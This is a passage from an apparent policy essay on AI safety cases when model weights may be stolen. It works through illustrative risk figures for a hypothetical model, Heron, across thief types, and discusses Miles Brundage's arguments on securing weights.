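The figures in branch 2 come from the fallback claims. Without them, the developer would put the risk from any copy at 10% a year. Under claim 3, it argues that open models already create half of that risk, which leaves 5% from Heron itself. Under claim 5, it argues that new defences prevent 60% of the rest, which leaves 2%. If a state has the copy, the developer uses claim 2 to put the added risk from the state's own attacks at 0.3%. There is also a 10% chance that the state's copy reaches criminals, which adds 10% of 2%, or 0.2%. This objective has to concern added risk, or the developer couldn't use claim 3.

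The case stays in branch 1 while suspicion is low, but it still has to count unnoticed thefts. If h is the risk from the hosted service, pᵢ the probability that a thief of type i has a copy, and sᵢ the yearly risk from that copy, the total is

h + p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃.

Each p grows as the weights get older. The table shows how much risk a year of silence adds.

| Thief | Chance of a theft each year if there were no alarms | Share that alarms stop | Unnoticed thefts per year | Yearly risk from a copy | Risk added by each year of silence |
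|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.002% |
| Insiders | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.010% |
| States | 4% | 10% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 0.018% |

Together these add 0.03 percentage points a year. The total starts at 0.04% and would reach the limit of 0.1% after two years, so the developer sets the expiry at 18 months, when the total will be 0.085%. Without the fallback claims, every copy would carry a 10% risk, and the total would reach the limit in about seven weeks.

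Six months after training, the total is 0.055%. An alarm then goes off, and investigators put the chance of a real theft at 8%. If only a state could have done it, the suspicion adds 8% of 0.5%, or 0.04 percentage points, which brings the total to 0.095% and keeps the case in branch 1. If investigators instead think there is a 6% chance that a state did it and a 2% chance that criminals did, the suspicion adds 0.07 points, which brings the total to 0.125% and switches the case to branch 2. The chance of theft is 8% both times, so the developer needs to estimate who the thief might be as well as whether there was a theft.

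Under Branch 2, if criminals certainly have a copy of Heron, the added risk is 2% a year, 20 times the limit, and the approval lapses. The branch can still give the board and the authorities a reasoned upper estimate of the danger, along with the premises that keep it from being higher. For example, if new defences could prevent 80% of the remaining harm instead of 60%, the 2% would fall to 1%.

The defeaters affect the expiry date differently. If staged thefts show that the alarms stop only 25% of insiders instead of 50%, the case would reach its limit after about 20 months, so the 18-month expiry can stand. If a state's copy proves to have a 50% chance of reaching criminals instead of 10%, the case would reach its limit after about 12 months, and the developer would have to bring the expiry forward.

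### If the copy must be safe, what does secrecy buy?

Branch 2 accepts a stolen copy that is 20 times as dangerous as the limit for the service allows. A critic could object that if a safety case is supposed to hold whether or not someone has stolen the weights, the copy should meet the same limit. But then the developer would have to meet the standard for releasing the weights openly, and keeping them secret would have no benefit, because a model that is safe in any thief's hands is also safe enough to publish.

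The objection would be right if theft were certain and every thief passed the copy on to everyone. Otherwise the standard can depend on the probability. Heron's hosted service leaves 0.06 points of the limit unused, so the yearly risk from a copy can be at most

0.06% / p,

where p is the probability that someone has stolen it. After an open release p is 100%, and the risk from the copies can be no more than 0.06%. With p at 5% it can be 1.2%, so secrecy lets the developer host a model whose copies would be 20 times as dangerous.

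The standard can also depend on the attacker. Heron's developer can usually keep criminals out, so for them it has to show that a theft is unlikely. For a state it can't keep out, it has to show that the outcome would be tolerable if that state had the weights. That is demanding, but much less so than showing that everyone could safely have them.

This answer fails in some important cases because it depends on p, which nobody can measure for the most capable states. If a state's chance of stealing Heron were 20% a year instead of 4%, the case would reach its limit after about seven months instead of two years, and nothing would alert the developer. The benefit of secrecy also shrinks as suspicion grows. At a 50% probability of theft, the case allows the copy to be only twice as dangerous as an openly released model.

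Very strict risk limits also allow very little risk from a stolen copy. Under the one-in-ten-million limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a developer facing a 5% probability of theft could accept a risk of at most two in a million from a stolen copy, even if the hosted service carried no risk. No test of defences or of a thief's intentions could support a figure that low. The critic is nearly right about the gravest harms, because the developer would need to show that the model can't cause them.

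Standards that vary by attacker also assume that a copy stays with whoever stole it. If a state's copy leaks onto the internet, the developer is in the same position as if it had released the weights itself. Even if each developer stays within its limit, the risks can add up. Ten developers that each keep their risk just below 0.1% a year could together create a risk of almost 1% a year, and a state that can steal from one of them can probably steal from several.

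Secrecy is therefore most useful to a developer that can keep p low. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks this is possible. His *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* responds to people who believe that developers can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. Algorithms are hard to keep secret because an employee can explain one in a sentence or two. Weights are easier to protect because they are huge and almost nobody needs direct access to them, so a data centre can let useful traffic through while blocking everything else. Brundage points out that governments have kept nuclear weapons secure while keeping them ready for use, and that companies routinely protect the private keys that internet security depends on. Governments and developers could also share the cost of the research.

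The comparisons are encouraging but imperfect, because a missing warhead leaves a gap in the stockpile and the owner of a stolen key can revoke it, while neither is true of copied weights. Brundage argues that weak security is a problem developers can fix, so it is no reason to give up on secrecy. Brundage doesn't claim that a theft would be harmless or that security was already good enough. In early 2025, Brundage expected that the level of security companies felt able to afford wouldn't stop sophisticated states from stealing extremely powerful systems.

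One of Brundage's goals, making the weights much more expensive to steal than to recreate, would also strengthen claim 2. Anyone who could afford the theft could then afford to train a similar model, so the theft would add little to what they could do unless they lacked the chips or the expertise. But Brundage notes that training runs would soon cost more than Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment that reportedly cost about $1 billion. As training gets more expensive, theft becomes a better bargain unless security improves at the same pace.

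Brundage doesn't want every AI system tightly secured, and the fallback claims suggest a way to choose which ones should be. If tests show that a model can't cause the harm, or that open models already match it at the specific task, its safety case may not need to assume that its weights are still secret. The developer can then spend its security budget on the models whose theft would matter most.
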